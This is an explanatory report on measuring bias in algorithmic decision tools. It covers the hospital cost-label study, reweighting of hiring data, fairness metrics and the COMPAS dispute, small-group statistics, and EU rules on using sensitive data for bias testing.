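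The sample covered 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as White at one large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically put forward patients who scored above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider their patients who scored above the 55th. If the score had measured need equally well for everyone, Black and White patients with the same score would have been about equally ill. But at the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Laboratory tests and blood pressure readings also showed that Black patients had more severe diabetes, anaemia, kidney failure and high blood pressure than White patients with the same score.

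The software did not use race as an input. Its bias came from the label it was trained to predict, which was each patient's medical costs over the following year. It predicted costs well for both groups. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and White patients $34,059. However, Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Everyone in the sample had insurance, so the researchers point to other barriers, such as transport, the demands of work and child care, distrust of the health system and doctors' perceptions of Black patients. Spending therefore reflected access to care as well as illness, and a model that predicted it accurately would underestimate Black patients' needs.

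The figure that people quote most comes from a simulation. The researchers replaced healthier White patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it until those at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of the selected group from 17.7% to 46.5%. It is a measure of the gap, not a forecast of what a better model would achieve, because the simulation used patients' actual illnesses, which no model knows in advance. For a more realistic estimate, they trained three new models in the same way on different labels and compared the patients in the top 3% of scores:

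| Label | Black share of top group | Top group's share of all costs | Top group's share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the label to the count of chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of selected patients who were Black. The patients selected this way accounted for less of the hospital's future spending but more of its patients' illness, so whether the new model is less accurate depends on the programme's purpose. The count may still understate illness among people with poor access to care, because doctors can only diagnose the patients they see.

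Human review made little difference. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black. Random selection among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and the gap between the two figures could easily be chance. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health would have given 29.2%.

After finishing their analysis, Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the developer, which repeated the work on 3,695,943 insured patients and confirmed the problem. It found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. A new label that combined predictions of health and cost reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. The researchers then began an unpaid collaboration with the developer to improve the product.

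That same month, New York's financial services and health regulators told UnitedHealth Group, whose Optum division sold the software, to either show that the software did not discriminate or stop using it, according to the Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* (2019). The company replied that the cost model was "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do". This was true, but it did not answer the regulators' complaint about using cost to judge need.

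This dataset would have passed routine checks, since the cost records were good and the model predicted costs well for both groups. In their playbook, Obermeyer and colleagues argue that no basic automated check can reveal a wrong target, so a person has to state what the algorithm ought to predict. They also report that, in their work with dozens of organisations, wrong targets were far more common than models that had the right target but predicted it poorly for some groups. They base this on experience rather than a survey, and organisations with label problems may have been especially likely to seek them out.

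*Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* goes further and claims that cost would have passed a conventional test of construct validity, the degree to which a measure captures what it is meant to measure. That seems too pessimistic. Cost would pass if the tester asked whether it measures the use of health care. But a tester who asked whether it measures need, and looked at Black and White patients separately, would find the problem, much as the 2019 study did.

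Software can help find the least biased label for a dataset once a person has proposed the candidates. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes a tool called AEquity, which its developers tried on 1,024 patient records balanced by race. They compared three candidate labels (total costs, avoidable costs and chronic conditions) and report that even a sample this small was enough to find the least biased one.

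### A worked example

Suppose the provider of the interview tool collects 10,000 past applications to one employer, 3,000 from women and 7,000 from men. Women make up 45% of the relevant labour pool, here meaning people in the area with suitable qualifications. The representation ratio is a group's share of the data divided by its share of the reference population:

0.30 / 0.45 ≈ 0.67

Women's share of the data is therefore about two-thirds of their share of the labour pool. The dataset is too large for chance to plausibly explain the difference.

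The employer hired 1,400 of the men (20%) and 360 of the women (12%). The gap in hiring labels is eight percentage points, and the women's rate is 0.6 times the men's. A model trained on these records may learn to give women lower scores, even without a column for sex, if other columns are good enough proxies for it.

A common remedy is reweighting, which changes how much each record counts in training so that the label no longer depends on group. The weight for each combination of group and label is the share of records it would have if the two were unrelated, divided by the share it actually has. Overall, the employer hired 17.6% of applicants, and hired women make up 3.6% of the records. The weight for a hired woman is therefore:

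(0.30 × 0.176) / 0.036 = 0.0528 / 0.036 ≈ 1.47

Each hired woman counts as almost one and a half people. The same formula gives weights of 0.88 for hired men, 0.94 for rejected women and 1.03 for rejected men. In the weighted data, 17.6% of each sex has the label "hired". Women still make up only 30% of the total, because the formula doesn't change the total weight of each sex. To raise women's share to 45% as well, the provider would have to give each hired woman a weight of 2.2. The training data would still contain only 360 hired women, and any oddities in their records would count more than double.

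Whether the provider should reweight depends on why the gap exists, which can't be determined from these totals. Managers may have preferred men, or the employer may have been filling two kinds of job and hired 24% of applicants for driving jobs and 8% for office jobs, whatever their sex. If 5,250 men and 750 women applied to drive, and 1,750 men and 2,250 women applied for office work, the employer would still have hired 1,400 men and 360 women. In that case, reweighting would create a disparity among applicants for driving jobs, with a hiring rate in the weighted data of 33% for women and 21% for men.

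Equal rates within each job could still hide discrimination if recruiters had steered women towards the office jobs, or if the women were better qualified than the men. A more thorough comparison, such as one of the methods in Ferrara's thesis, tests whether a ranking still depends on a protected characteristic after accounting for the other information about each person. But someone must still decide which information is a legitimate reason for a difference. The provider would have to find out what each job required and how the employer advertised it, and ideally have recruiters rate some applications again without knowing the applicants' sex.

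### Representative of whom, and how precisely?

The ratio of 0.67 depends on which reference population the provider chooses. If the provider uses working-age adults, of whom about half are women, the ratio is 0.6. If it uses the employer's past applicants, the ratio is 1 by definition. If the vacancies were all for lorry drivers and women held 20% of the relevant licences, the ratio would be 1.5 and women would look overrepresented.

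The right comparison population partly depends on the purpose of the check. To judge whether a model will work, the provider should compare the data with future applicants, the people the model will score. To judge whether the employer's recruitment discouraged women from applying, the qualified labour pool is the better comparison. It seems sensible to report both. A provider that reports only the comparison with future applicants may miss that the job adverts mostly reached men. If it reports only the comparison with the labour pool, it may adjust the data to match people who will never apply. The provider should also record which populations it will use before calculating anything, because if it tries enough of them it can usually find one that makes the data look good.

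Article 10 requires "sufficiently representative" data without giving a number. One statistical reading is that each group's share of the data should be close to its share of the reference population. This is easy to check, but a dataset of 100 applicants with 45 women would pass even though it is far too small to train a hiring tool.

A more useful reading concerns precision. Suppose the provider holds back a fifth of its 10,000 records as test data, including 72 hired women and 280 hired men, and the tool recommends about 70% of the people whom the employer hired. The 95% margin of error on the figure for women is:

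1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3 / 72) ≈ 0.11

The true figure for women could plausibly be anywhere from 59% to 81%. A difference between the sexes would have to be about 17 percentage points for the provider to have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level. If hired women over 50 were a tenth of the total, there would be about seven test records for them, too few to support a useful conclusion. Ferrara accounts for this limit in the audit by calculating the smallest disparity that a test could detect for a group of a given size. He uses a standard large-sample test for big groups and Bayesian methods for small ones.

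A provider could therefore call its data sufficiently representative if the data were enough to reliably detect a gap of, say, five points for every group that matters. The test data would need roughly 1,300 hired women and as many hired men, which is about 18 times as many women as it has now. The quickest way to reach that number would be to collect a far larger proportion of women's records than women's share of the labour pool, so a dataset could pass this test and fail the one based on shares. For training data, the provider can train the model on more and more women's records and check whether the errors for women keep falling. If they do, it doesn't have enough of those records.

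An assessor could apply any of these tests, but someone has to decide what result counts as a pass. Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act*, translate the Act's requirements into a list of practical checks. Its checks for fairness in data are to look for representation gaps and to confirm that sampling gives balanced representation. The list gives no threshold for an acceptable gap, and neither check would have caught the problem with the hospital software's label.

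### Records, owners and bought-in data

These checks are only possible if someone has recorded where the data came from. A datasheet for the 10,000 applications would list the employer, the years covered, who decided what counted as "hired", and any applications left out. It should also describe known gaps, such as the missing salaries. Buscemi and colleagues include datasheets in their list, along with lineage tracking (a log of every change to the data) and records of dataset versions. Their case study is a system at the manufacturer Scania that detects cyberattacks on vehicles, so it offers little evidence about how well the checks work on records about people.

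Version records matter because a small change to a dataset can invalidate an earlier bias check. If an engineer deletes rows with missing salaries after a colleague has finished the bias report, the report could describe a dataset that is 30% women while the model is trained on one that is 25% women. Without version records, the team may not notice the difference. The provider will also need the exact data it used if a rejected applicant complains two years later.

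Someone must also have the authority to approve or refuse a dataset. In their playbook, Obermeyer and colleagues recommend that a senior executive act as "steward" of all the organisation's algorithms, keep an inventory of them and work with a diverse committee. The first task may be to find out what an algorithm predicts. In one scenario in the playbook, the head of the team using a health algorithm says only that it predicts "risk", and a colleague learns that it predicts costs only by reading the developer's promotional material.

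Purchased data are harder to check. The buyer may not know how the seller chose the records or who applied the labels, and it can't ask recruiters to rate the applications again if the seller supplies only a table of scores. A careful buyer would ask for the seller's documentation and a sample of the original records before signing a contract. If the seller refuses, the buyer can still compare the data with its own records, but it may never learn the cause of any differences.

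### What European practitioners report

Two University of Amsterdam studies give some idea of how far ordinary practice is from this. In *Machine Learning Practitioners' Views on Data Quality*, Wang, Irion and colleagues (2026) surveyed 185 people in 24 EU countries who work on machine-learning products, from data labellers to managers. They recruited participants in November 2024 through online groups and professional contacts, who passed the survey on. To encourage honest answers, they kept the survey anonymous and asked about daily work without mentioning legal obligations.

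Filling in missing values was the most common activity, reported by two-thirds of the respondents. Asked about the problems they faced, 43% named missing critical values, 41% a lack of documentation and 30% data bias. The figure for bias is hard to interpret because people who never compare groups are unlikely to find it. Respondents who worked on fair representation were more likely to report bias as a problem, with a correlation of 0.58. Wang and colleagues suggest this is because teams take up such work where problems are already visible or severe, not because the work is useless.

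The most common motive for fixing data was model performance, which 68% cited. That may explain why missing values get more attention than bias, since missing values often lower overall accuracy while bias against a small group may hardly affect it. Respondents who worked with legal teams were familiar with an average of 3.8 aspects of data protection, compared with 1.9 for those who didn't. But legal teams may be more common in large companies and regulated industries, where staff know more about these rules anyway.

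For the second study, *Detective Work We Shouldn't Have to Do*, Wang, Groth and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 practitioners between April and December 2025. Ten worked with data or models, and four were legal and compliance staff in auditing. Each interview lasted about an hour and covered a real data problem from the participant's work, along with made-up scenarios about bias in a model already in use, a dataset of unclear origin, and preparation for an audit.

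None of the interviewees' organisations had a unified tool for assessing bias that would meet Article 10, and teams commonly relied on ad hoc scripts. They usually wrote documentation afterwards, and it soon went out of date. One data scientist at a bank spent weeks each year producing a 200-page compliance report, and said that tracing a dataset from its source to the final model would mean going through five teams and seven tools. Responsibility was often unclear. One interviewee's team thought the legal department was reviewing its procedures, while the legal department thought the team was in control of them.

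The interviewees disagreed about what to do in the scenario with a dataset of unclear origin. Several said they would block the dataset until they knew how the supplier had collected it and on what legal basis. Others admitted that deadlines sometimes take priority, and one said they might try the data "just to see if it helps".

Neither study used a random sample, both overrepresent large organisations, and people may describe their own work too favourably. Both studies also come from the same research team, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent groups. The 14 interviews can't show how common a problem is. But most of these biases would make practice look better than it is, because large companies have more staff for this work and few people exaggerate their own failings.

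Both studies also took place before the EU postponed the Article 10 duties, when companies still expected them to apply from August 2026, so companies may now feel less urgency. One compliance staff member told Wang, Groth and colleagues that after lawyers had signed off the first version of a design, teams felt "free to do whatever we want", at least until the next big review. If teams add new data before that review, the lawyers' approval doesn't cover the dataset they are using.

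## Which measure of bias should be used, and why do the measures conflict?

No single measure of bias suits every system. Researchers have proposed several, and most express a reasonable idea of fairness. But when groups differ in their base rates (the share of each group for whom the outcome is positive), an imperfect tool can't satisfy all of them. The choice should depend mainly on how the tool's mistakes affect people. An organisation also needs to choose before it sees the results, because afterwards it can often find a measure that the tool passes.

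### The measures, on one set of records

COMPAS is a commercial tool that scores US criminal defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. The counts below come from *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, in which the news organisation ProPublica compared scores from 2013 and 2014 in Broward County, Florida, with arrests over the next two years. The developer labels scores of 1 to 4 "low", and ProPublica treated everyone with a higher score as flagged.

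| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, arrested again | 1,369 | 505 |
| Flagged, not arrested again | 805 | 349 |
| Not flagged, arrested again | 532 | 461 |
| Not flagged, not arrested again | 990 | 1,139 |
| Total | 3,696 | 2,454 |

A "positive" here is someone whom police arrested again, so the word refers to a bad outcome for the person. In the formulas, D = 1 means the tool flagged someone, Y = 1 means the person was a positive, and P(D = 1 | Y = 0) is the share of non-positives whom the tool flagged.

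The simplest requirement is equal selection rates, or statistical parity: P(D = 1) should be the same in each group. COMPAS violated it by flagging 59% of Black defendants and 35% of White defendants. The moral basis for statistical parity is that groups should share benefits and burdens equally, regardless of their records. This is attractive if the records are suspect, or if they are accurate but reflect an unjust past. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, considers statistical parity well suited to hiring and admissions but hard to justify for predicting reoffending.

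A second approach compares mistakes among people with the same outcome:

False positive rate: FPR = P(D = 1 | Y = 0)

False negative rate: FNR = P(D = 0 | Y = 1)

COMPAS had flagged 805 of the 1,795 Black defendants who were not arrested again, a false positive rate of 45%. The rate for White defendants was 23%. The false negative rate was lower for Black defendants, at 28% compared with 48% for White defendants. People who care about these rates think that someone who stays out of trouble should not be more likely to be wrongly flagged because of their group.

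Some people require only equal true positive rates (TPR = 1 − FNR) and call this "equal opportunity". *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) uses the term this way, but *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (2017) uses it for equal false positive rates. A contract that promises equal opportunity should therefore include the formula.

Precision, or positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people who are truly positive:

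PPV = P(Y = 1 | D = 1)

Precision was 63% for Black defendants and 59% for White defendants. Equal precision is meant to ensure that a judge has no reason to take a flag more seriously for one group than for another.

Calibration requires that among people with the same score s, the share of positives, P(Y = 1 | S = s), be the same in each group. A stricter version also requires the score to be a correct probability, so that 70% of people who score 0.7 are positive. A calibrated tool can still have unequal precision. For example, suppose a tool flags people who score 0.6 or 0.9, and both scores are correct probabilities for men and women. If the flagged men split evenly between the two scores, precision for men is 75%. If four in five flagged women scored 0.6 and the rest scored 0.9, precision for women is 66%.

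All of these measures compare group averages, so a tool can pass them and still treat particular people badly. Individual fairness requires similar people to get similar results, which is the old principle of treating like cases alike. *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* credits the formal version to Cynthia Dwork and colleagues. If f is a person's score and d(x, y) is how much two people differ in ways that matter for the decision, then:

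|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ d(x, y)

The difficulty is in defining d, the measure of how different two applicants are. Someone has to decide whether a year's career break counts as a difference, which is often what people disagree about.

Counterfactual fairness requires that a person would have received the same decision as a member of another group. For someone in group a with record x:

P(D(a) = 1 | x, a) = P(D(b) = 1 | x, a)

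Here D(b) is the decision the same person would have received if they had belonged to group b. The moral idea is that group membership should not cause the outcome. Changing the name on a CV tests only part of this, because a female applicant who had grown up as a man might also have had different schooling and fewer career breaks. A full test needs a causal model of those differences, and nobody can check that model against a life the applicant did not live. Even so, *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* makes a good case for looking at single decisions, since group measures do not show why any one applicant failed.

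### The COMPAS dispute

In 2016 ProPublica concluded, mainly from error rates, that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. The disparity in false positives grew when ProPublica counted only scores of 8 or more, instead of using the lower cut-off that critics had questioned. Black defendants were then three times as likely as White defendants to be falsely rated "high risk". Criminal history did not fully explain the gap. Among defendants whom police did not arrest again, Chouldechova found that the odds of being flagged were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for White ones, and still 1.72 times as high after she adjusted for age, sex, prior offences and the seriousness of the charge.

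Northpointe, the developer, replied in its *Response to ProPublica* that it "unequivocally rejects" the finding of racial bias. Its argument relied on precision, which was similar for both groups. Other researchers found that the scores were also well calibrated by race.

ProPublica's data contained an error, though it does not settle the argument. ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* defends one of its main analyses as covering only people with two years of records. But Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that ProPublica had applied the cut-off in its two-year datasets only to people who had not reoffended, so the datasets contained too many reoffenders. This inflates the base rates and precision but has little effect on the false positive and false negative rates, because each is calculated only among people with the same outcome.

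Both sides' main figures could therefore be right. ProPublica counted how many of the people who did not reoffend had been flagged by the tool, while Northpointe counted how many of the flagged people reoffended.

### Why an imperfect tool cannot satisfy every measure

Chouldechova showed that ProPublica's finding follows from Northpointe's when base rates differ. If p is a group's base rate, then:

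FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × TPR

This follows from arithmetic. In a group of 1,000 people with a base rate of 50%, there are 500 positives. A tool with a true positive rate of 0.8 flags 400 of them. If its precision is also 0.8, those 400 are 80% of everyone it flags, so it also wrongly flags 100 of the 500 non-positives, which is a false positive rate of 20%.

A second group of 1,000 has a base rate of 20%. The same tool correctly flags 160 of the 200 positives and, with a precision of 0.8, wrongly flags 40 people. This group has 800 non-positives, so the false positive rate is only 5%. Someone who would never have reoffended is four times as likely to be wrongly flagged in the first group, although the tool detects positives equally well in both groups and a flag is equally likely to be correct in both.

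In the COMPAS data, the base rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for White defendants. When base rates differ, a tool with equal precision for both groups must have unequal false positive rates, unequal false negative rates, or both. The only exceptions are tools that never flag anyone wrongly or never flag anyone correctly. Chouldechova calculated that if COMPAS had the same precision for both groups, lowering the false positive rate for Black defendants to that of White defendants would raise the false negative rate for Black defendants to around 70%.

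The formula covers yes-or-no flags. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores. They set three conditions: scores are calibrated within each group, in the strict sense; positives have the same average score in both groups; and non-positives have the same average score in both groups. A tool can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or both groups have the same base rate.

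The reason takes a few lines. Let x be the average score of the positives and y the average score of the non-positives. In a calibrated group the average score equals the base rate, so:

p·x + (1 − p)·y = p

This rearranges to y = p(1 − x + y). The other two conditions make x and y the same in both groups. For the equation to hold for two different values of p, the bracket must be zero, so y = 0 and x = 1. Every non-positive then scores 0 and every positive scores 1, which is perfect prediction.

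Equal base rates make fairness in this sense possible but don't guarantee it. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that a tool could meet the conditions by giving everyone the same score, which would be useless. They also stress that the theorem holds however the scores are produced. Replacing the software with a panel of judges who estimate risk would not remove the conflict.

### Can anyone avoid the conflict?

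One reply is to settle for approximate fairness. When groups have similar base rates, the formula gives them similar false positive rates. With precision and the true positive rate at 0.8, base rates of 50% and 45% give false positive rates of 20% and about 16%, a difference many people would accept. Better prediction also narrows the gap. If precision and the true positive rate both rise to 0.9 in the earlier example, the false positive rates fall from 20% and 5% to 10% and 2.5%, which halves the difference.

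Kleinberg and colleagues proved that a tool can nearly meet all three conditions only if its predictions are nearly perfect or the groups' base rates are nearly equal. Neither was true of COMPAS. Chouldechova found that small differences in precision allow a wide range of error rates, but if both error rates for Black defendants exactly matched those for White defendants, precision would be about 70% for Black defendants and 59% for White defendants. If a court matched the error rates by using separate cut-offs, a White defendant could object that it flagged White defendants at a lower level of risk than Black defendants.

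Another reply, which seems the most useful in practice, is to choose the measure by context. False positive rates deserve a lot of weight when a flag can lengthen a penalty. Chouldechova considers a simple rule under which flagged defendants get the longest penalty and everyone else gets the shortest. Among people who don't reoffend, the difference between the groups' average penalties then equals the gap between the longest and shortest penalties multiplied by the difference in false positive rates. If a flag meant ten extra months in jail, the COMPAS figures imply that Black defendants who didn't reoffend would serve about two months more on average than White defendants who didn't reoffend.

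For the hospital programme that offered extra nursing, missing a sick patient was the more serious mistake, so false negatives mattered more. Calibration matters wherever a person uses the score as a probability. Kleinberg and colleagues note that if decision-makers know the same score means different things for two groups, they have an incentive to treat people with that score differently depending on their group.

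In hiring, the most relevant rate is probably the true positive rate, the share of good applicants whom the tool selects. An employer usually can't calculate this from its own records, because it rarely learns how rejected applicants would have performed. Precision, the share of selected applicants who turn out to be good, is easier to measure because the employer can observe how the people it hired perform, but that is a poor reason to prefer it. The lack of data on rejected applicants is another reason to interview a few applicants at random.

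A third reply is that the base rates may be wrong, because the COMPAS data record arrests, not offences. Chouldechova cites FBI figures for 2015 showing that police cleared only 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes, so many people counted as "not arrested again" may have reoffended. If half of each group reoffended, but police caught 80% of the reoffenders in one group and 60% in the other, the recorded base rates would be 40% and 30%, a difference due entirely to policing.

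The objection is serious, and it resembles the problem of biased labels in training data. But it doesn't support any particular measure. If arrests are misleading, false positive rates calculated from them are wrong too, and nobody can tell from these records how far the true base rates differ. The objection is mainly a reason to look for a better outcome to measure before arguing about formulas.

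### The four-fifths rule and chance

Many audits use measures such as the impact ratio, which compare decisions, not outcomes. If a tool selects 30% of women and 40% of men, the impact ratio is 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75, which fails the four-fifths rule.

The impact ratio depends heavily on whether the auditor counts acceptances or refusals. A bank that approves 98% of one group and 90% of another has an impact ratio of 0.92 and passes easily, but it refuses the second group five times as often as the first. An auditor should therefore report the rates as well as the ratio.

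The four-fifths rule measures the size of a gap in selection rates, while a significance test measures whether chance could plausibly have produced the gap, which depends on the number of people. An employer that selects four of ten men and three of ten women has a ratio of 0.75 and fails the rule, although selecting one more woman would have made the rates equal. An employer that selects 50% of 10,000 men and 42% of 10,000 women has a ratio of 0.84 and passes, although chance would almost never produce such a gap and 800 more women would have been selected at the men's rate. With very large groups, however, a significance test can flag small gaps that may not matter much, such as rates of 50% and 49% among 100,000 applicants of each sex.

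The uncertainty is large for small groups. If a tool selects 40% of a group of 50, the 95% margin of error is about 14 percentage points, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 26% to 54%. If the highest group's rate is known to be 50%, the measured impact ratio is 0.8, but the true ratio could be as low as 0.5 or slightly above 1. Even a tool that gives everyone in two groups of 50 the same 40% chance of selection would fail the four-fifths rule about one time in three.

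The rule is also losing official support in the US. TrustList's *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule* reports that the EEOC voted 2–1 to rescind it. Federal personnel regulations had already dropped their references to the 1978 guidelines on 31 July, according to the law firm NT Lakis. Employers still have to compare groups to guard against disparate-impact claims, and 0.8 may well remain a convention because it is well known.

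### Small and overlapping groups

Grouping people by both sex and ethnicity can reveal disparities that grouping them by either one alone would miss. Suppose a tool scores 100 applicants from each of four groups and selects 40 White men, 20 Black men, 20 White women and 40 Black women for interview. The selection rate is 30% for men, for women, for White applicants and for Black applicants, but Black men and White women are selected at half the rate of White men and Black women.

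*Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* defines a standard for catching this. It considers a large collection of subgroups and sets a limit γ:

(subgroup's share of the population) × |subgroup's selection rate − overall selection rate| ≤ γ

An auditing algorithm either passes the tool or identifies a subgroup that breaks the limit. Each group in the example has a value of 0.25 × 0.10 = 0.025, so the tool fails if γ is 0.01. Multiplying by the subgroup's share keeps very small groups, whose data are noisy, from dominating the audit, but it also gives those groups the least protection. A tool that selects half of all applicants but nobody from a subgroup that makes up 1% of them has a value of only 0.005 for that subgroup, and would pass.

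Finer divisions also create more comparisons with less data for each. Two sexes, five ethnic groups and three age bands make 30 groups, so 1,500 applicants average 50 per group. If an auditor runs 30 independent tests at the usual 5% level on a fair tool, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 79%. A standard correction, dividing the 5% by 30, controls false alarms but widens the margin of error for the earlier group of 50 from 14 percentage points to about 22, so the audit will miss all but very large disparities.

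The Bayesian test for small groups in Ferrara's thesis comes from *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025). The test simulates many selection rates that are consistent with the data and reports the range in which most of them fall. If a tool selected two of eight applicants, and every rate seemed equally likely beforehand, the 95% range would run from about 7% to 60%. A range that wide shows that the data can't settle whether there is a disparity. Auditors should say that instead of reporting "no significant disparity," which sounds like a clean result. They could get a clearer answer by pooling several years of data or several employers' records. These methods also assume that the auditor knows each person's group, which is often not the case.

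### Choosing a flattering measure

An auditor who wants a tool to pass can try different groupings with one measure, or switch between measures, until it does. *Fairness Hacking* (2023) distinguishes between these two methods and treats the first as a form of p-hacking, in which a researcher runs many tests and reports the convenient ones. The paper shows that both methods are possible on real datasets, and that measures of individual fairness are vulnerable too.

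The COMPAS table shows how easy this is. A vendor could report that precision was 63% for Black defendants and 59% for White ones, and that the share of correct predictions was 64% and 67%. Both comparisons look fine, but neither reveals that the false positive rate was nearly twice as high for Black defendants. A report limited to race would also miss a difference between the sexes. ProPublica estimated that 47.5% of women with a "high risk" rating reoffended within two years, compared with 61.2% of men, so the rating overstated women's risk relative to men's. The developer offered a separate test for women, but Broward County did not use it.

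The choice of cut-off also affects the measured bias. An employer that invites nearly everyone to a first interview will have an impact ratio near 1 at that stage, however unequal its final selection is, so an audit of that stage alone would be accurate but nearly useless for detecting bias in who gets hired.

A model can also treat groups differently and still produce similar results for them. Ferrara describes a model that favours a group on one input and penalises it on another, so that the effects cancel out in its selection rates. His check calculates how much each input contributed to each decision, then trains a second model to predict people's group from those contributions. If the predictions are better than chance, the first model is treating the groups differently in some respect. This standard is demanding enough to also flag a tool for hiring lorry drivers that relied on a legally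 required licence, if more men than women held one.

The obvious defence against selective reporting is to write down the measures, groups and cut-offs before anyone sees the results, and then to publish every comparison. *Fairness Hacking* recommends adjusting confidence intervals for the number of comparisons. This deals with searching through groupings for a favourable result, but does little about choosing a measure because it makes the tool look fair. A regulator can limit that choice by prescribing the measure, as New York City does with the impact ratio for hiring tools, though vendors may then improve that figure and neglect other measures.

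### Matching the measures to discrimination law

None of these formulas is a legal test of discrimination. *Co-designing for Compliance* (2026), a paper on monitoring hiring systems, explains that an EU court may find discrimination even if a system passes a fairness measure, and may find a justification for a system that fails one. The paper still describes the measures as valuable for identifying risks.

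The measure that best fits a claim of indirect discrimination in the EU is probably a conditional version of equal selection rates, which compares people only with others who share some legitimate characteristic. *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* proposed one such measure, conditional demographic disparity, as standard evidence for courts to start from. In the earlier example of an employer with driving and office jobs, a comparison within each job would have found no disparity. The main dispute is again over which characteristic to use. Comparing only people with the required licence is easy to defend, but comparing only people without career breaks could conceal discrimination against mothers.

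The formulas also match US law only loosely. *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination* (2025) observes that fairness research often reduces disparate treatment to the use of a protected variable, whereas legal investigations depend on context. For disparate impact, a ratio below 0.8 is only initial evidence, since the employer can still validate its procedure. To check whether the procedure predicts job performance equally well for each group, the employer needs something like calibration, which Chouldechova describes as a widely accepted standard in educational and psychological testing. A US employer therefore has reason to measure both the ratio and calibration.

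The law also limits what a company can do about a bad result. Chouldechova suggests that one way to equalise error rates is to set a different cut-off for each group, but US employers can't lawfully do this. An employer that wants equal error rates would have to use other means, such as better data or different inputs.

Following the EU AI Act won't settle these matters either. In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) describe the Act's technical requirements as only a first level of conformity and note that employment and anti-discrimination law also apply. A provider could examine its data as Article 10 requires and still sell a tool whose results an employer cannot justify in court.

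## How can bias be measured when group membership is unknown?

To compare selection rates by ethnicity, an auditor must know each applicant's ethnicity, but most organisations have no record of it. Many never asked, and others are not allowed to. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2026) explains that US lenders must not discriminate by race, yet federal rules generally bar them from collecting applicants' race except for mortgages. A company may also prefer not to know, because records showing that its tool rejects far more Black applicants could become evidence against it.

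In the EU, the problem mainly concerns four protected characteristics. *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems* (Van Bekkum, 2024) lists six that the EU's non-discrimination directives protect: age, sex, disability, religion or belief, ethnic origin and sexual orientation. Only the last four are also special category data, the personal data that EU law restricts most tightly. An employer can therefore record applicants' sex and age under the ordinary data protection rules, but the tighter restrictions apply to recording their ethnicity or disability.

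### Why deleting the column does not help

Deleting the ethnicity column leaves proxies such as the postcode in place, and some proxies are hard to spot. Van Bekkum gives an example based on a real audit of the Dutch education agency. A government agency pays larger grants to students who live away from home, and uses a tool to find students who falsely claim to have moved out. The tool uses type of education, age and distance from the parents' home. It doesn't use ethnicity, but if students from one ethnic group tend to live closer to their parents, the tool may flag them more often. The agency can't check whether this happens without knowing some students' ethnicity. Public statistics on ethnicity by postcode would probably mislead it, because they describe all residents, not just the students with grants.

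Deleting group membership can also make predictions less accurate, and *Protecting the Protected Group* (2019) shows that this can leave both groups and the lender worse off. Suppose a bank lends only when the chance of repayment is at least 60%, and its applicants have one of two kinds of credit record. With the first kind, 80% of group A and 20% of group B repay, and with the second kind the rates are reversed. If each kind of record is split equally between the groups, a bank that knows each applicant's group can lend to the half who have an 80% chance of repaying. Without that information, the bank sees a 50% repayment rate for both kinds of record and lends to nobody.

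Real data are rarely so extreme, and a bank that used ethnicity this way would usually be breaking the law. It is better to keep the attribute out of the model but let the people who test the model see it. In Europe, data protection law makes it hard to give testers that access.

### The legal route in the EU

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) bans the use of special category data unless an exception applies. Explicit consent is one, but people must give it freely. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, points out that someone applying for a mortgage may feel pressured to agree, which would generally make the consent invalid. Another exception requires an EU or national law that serves a substantial public interest, and van Bekkum knew of no national law that allowed bias testing of AI.

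The original Article 10(5) of the EU AI Act was meant to fill this gap by letting providers of high-risk systems use special category data to find and correct bias. The Digital Omnibus deleted it six days before it was due to apply. Its replacement, Article 4a, already applies, although the duties in Article 10 do not yet. According to the recitals in the Official Journal of the European Union, lawmakers wanted providers to be able to prepare for those duties lawfully.

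Article 4a keeps the six conditions of the old paragraph, and an organisation must meet all of them as well as the GDPR's usual rules:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job effectively.
- Technical measures limit reuse of the data, with state-of-the-art security and privacy protection such as pseudonymisation (replacing names with codes).
- Only authorised people bound by confidentiality have access, under strict and documented controls.
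- No other party receives the data or gains access to them.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- Its records explain why it strictly needed these data and why other data would not have been enough.

The deletion rule works better for a single test before sale than for years of monitoring, because a provider that corrects a bias in March may have to collect data on people's ethnicity again to check for drift a year later.

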